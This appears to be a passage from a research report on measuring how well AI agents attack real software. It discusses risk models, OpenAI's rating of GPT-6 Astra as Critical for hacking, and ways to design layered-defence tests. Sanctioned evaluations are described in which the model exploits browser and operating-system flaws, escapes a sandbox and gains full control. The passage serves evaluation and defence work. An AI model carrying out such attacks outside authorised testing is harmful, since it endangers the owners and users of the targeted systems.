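The models leave out any new defences that organisations adopt in response to AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no working safeguards.

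These models do not include the deployment shares. The researchers decided against modelling a typical network in detail because networks vary and data on particular set-ups are sparse. That is sensible, but it means that an expert who estimates the chance of breaking into "a small company" has to average mentally over all small companies, with and without firewalls. Any allowance for the realism gap is part of that single estimate, so nobody else can check it.

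Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for locating disagreements, since two experts with different totals can see which factor they disagree on. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a different approach, which is to identify the steps that use at least 10% of an attack's resources and measure how much AI reduces the resources they need. This suits campaigns well, because the resources needed for each attempt limit how many targets an attacker can try.

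### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

AI developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards, usually without publishing an estimate of how often it would succeed against deployed software. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that no single benchmark can settle such a question and proposes combining many kinds of evidence in a network of probabilities.

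OpenAI sets its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches Critical, the highest level for hacking, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against "hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

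On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI immediately tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

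The published evidence came from harder tests than bare web targets, which played no part in the final judgement. OpenAI had previously used CVE-Bench to assess the lower threshold, High, but retired it because the newest models had saturated it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, though OpenAI suspected that memorised material had helped. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands, and OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any attempt reached the last stage. OpenAI also cautioned that the test runs the engine with its ordinary protections but without the full browser.

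OpenAI assembled an internal set of 20 more recent V8 flaws to avoid memorised material, and Astra achieved code execution on this set much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is better evidence of skill than the perfect score. While attacking these flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown ones, which is directly relevant to the first condition of the threshold.

In expert-led tests, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a hardened operating system, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. Staff supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

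The browser test accidentally became a paired test of the realism gap. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections, which had made it an easier target. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. Those 12 hours measure only the work of adapting an existing attack, so an attempt that started with the official release might have taken longer than 41 hours or failed.

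OpenAI's accounts of the operating-system test differ slightly. *Path to Astra* describes an attack that combined several flaws, but according to the system card, Astra found several and used one. The difference matters because a system that an attacker can defeat with one flaw has fewer effective layers than one that requires several.

These tests are strong evidence that Astra can defeat some well-protected products, but they don't give a success rate. OpenAI mentions several expert-led evaluations but reports results for two targets, and it doesn't say how many attempts failed. It also doesn't say how many successes would count as "many" systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the process as a "holistic risk assessment". A holistic judgement can reasonably give two impressive attacks more weight than a low average, but others can't repeat that judgement.

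People can also interpret the bar differently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 policy, said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". OpenAI may soon change the threshold, since it is rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI later gave the same rating to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

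A developer can apply a threshold of this kind without a good estimate of how often the model would succeed against deployed software. If wrongly calling a model safe is much worse than wrongly calling it dangerous, the developer should add safeguards while it is still unsure how dangerous the model is, as OpenAI did in August. The label "Critical" is not an estimate of the probability that Astra would break into a particular company.

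### Four meanings of "hardened"

Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding and the Critical rating can both be true, despite the apparent conflict, because "hardened" describes very different amounts of protection.

| Target | Protections that were on | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
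| V8 in ExploitBench | The engine's usual memory protections | The rest of the browser, including its process sandbox |
| OpenAI's browser, final stage | Those of the official stable release, including the sandbox | A user to deceive into opening the file, and any monitoring mentioned in OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's operating system | An unspecified "hardened configuration" | The break-in that would first give an attacker an account |
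| Irregular's "fully hardened" targets | Not defined | Not defined |

Astra achieved Irregular's browser result with the sandbox turned off, but in OpenAI's test it also had to escape the sandbox. An evaluator who recorded both results as "browser exploited" would be treating two different achievements as the same.

The tests also gave Astra different resources. OpenAI allowed web access and reported runs of 12 to 41 hours, whereas Irregular ran its tests without the public internet. The targets may also have differed in difficulty, but OpenAI has withheld the names of the products in its tests while their makers fix the flaws.

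Irregular's negative result is based on few targets, at least in its most difficult category. FrontierCyber has seven Elite challenges, according to OpenAI's system card. If they were no harder than the Hard ones, on which Astra succeeded 39% of the time, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably are harder. But zero successes in seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%, so the result doesn't show that Astra can't defeat such targets.

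A company's network can also be hardened but not monitored, as Zero Energy was. Reports would be easier to compare if, instead of calling a target "hardened", they listed which protections were on, which were off, and where the agent started.

### Tests that would fill in the missing terms

The most useful new test would keep the same flaw and add one layer at a time. For the language school's website, the builders could run the agent against the bare application, then add a rate limiter, then a blocking filter. They would also need to repeat the bare runs to allow for chance, and to check that ordinary visitors could still use the site. Liu and colleagues made defences optional in PACEbench's environments, so the missing comparison without a filter would probably have required little extra engineering.

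Labour is the main expense. Each flaw in CVE-Bench took its builders 5 to 24 hours. If adding and checking one layer for one flaw took as long, five layers on 40 flaws would take 1,000 to 4,800 hours. Reusing one filter across many applications should reduce this considerably, though each application would still need its own check.

The number of runs also grows with the number of layers. Five layers can be on or off in 32 combinations, so testing 40 flaws with five attempts each in every combination would take 6,400 runs. A smaller plan uses 12 set-ups: the bare target, the full set of layers, each layer added alone to the bare target, and each layer removed alone from the full set. This would take 2,400 runs and reveal many of the cases in which two layers do the same job.

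Builders should publish the filter's rules and thresholds, the kernel version, the launch command and the agent's budget. This takes little work, because they already have the information. *ExploitBench* goes further and fixes the date of every dependency, so anyone who rebuilds a target later gets the same software. It also limits agents to 300 turns instead of a set time, because a slow connection would lower a model's score under a time limit.

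If builders publish everything, later models may train on it. A private set like OpenAI's 20 recent flaws avoids this, but outsiders can't check its quality. Builders could publish the settings while withholding the secrets and working attacks. They could also replace the flaws regularly, but they would have to repeat much of the construction work each time.

Any test with an active defender or a set of protections also needs control runs without them. These runs are cheap compared with building a large range. For example, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 12 more runs would cost about $2,000, while the range took five months to build. Setting up the control could still take weeks if the builders had not made the defences easy to switch off.

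Human baselines help explain why an agent fails. If skilled people also fail when a filter protects the target, the task may be close to impossible, and the agent's failure is weak evidence that it lacks ability. If they succeed easily, the agent has a specific weakness that a newer model may not share. A baseline also gives the cost of the attack without AI, which is needed for a risk model.

People are expensive, however. Five experts working for 20 hours each on one range would cost $15,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. Cybench uses a cheaper substitute, the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle in a competition. Murray and colleagues point out that this reflects the best team rather than the average one, and that a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult. Bounties are another rough guide, since they give attacks a market price. Google offers $10,000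 to the first researcher who submits a working attack on each of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, including flaws that are already public.

The shares in the weighted sum can come from a count of deployments, but not from an experiment on an agent. A hosting company could count how many of its customers' sites run a vulnerable plugin, how many of those also meet the other preconditions, and how many have a filter that blocks the attack. The company can see settings that an outside scan would miss. The count would mainly require staff time and protection of customers' privacy, and the result would describe only that company's customers.

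### The case for keeping bare containers

Bare container tests are still useful because they are cheap enough for a developer to repeat many times during training. At GPT-4o's costs on CVE-Bench, five attempts at all 40 tasks would have cost $120 to $340. Testing a model against a single hardened browser can take more than a day and produce only one result.

Isolated containers test whether an agent can exploit a flaw when no other defences are in the way. Adding a defence rarely makes the attack easier if the flaw and settings stay the same. An agent that can't exploit a flaw in the container after many attempts is therefore unlikely to exploit it behind a firewall, though it may still get into the organisation through a reused password. This makes a low score, from a test with a generous budget, stronger evidence that an agent can't exploit the same flaws in deployed software than a high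 score is that it can.

That use disappears once every strong model scores near the maximum, as has happened with CVE-Bench. The old tasks can still screen smaller and openly downloadable models, and harder flaws can restore some of the difference between strong models' scores. ExploitBench's 16 stages also help, because they show how far each model got, and two models that both fail to run code may have stopped at very different points. Every test that adds a layer still needs the bare container as a control.
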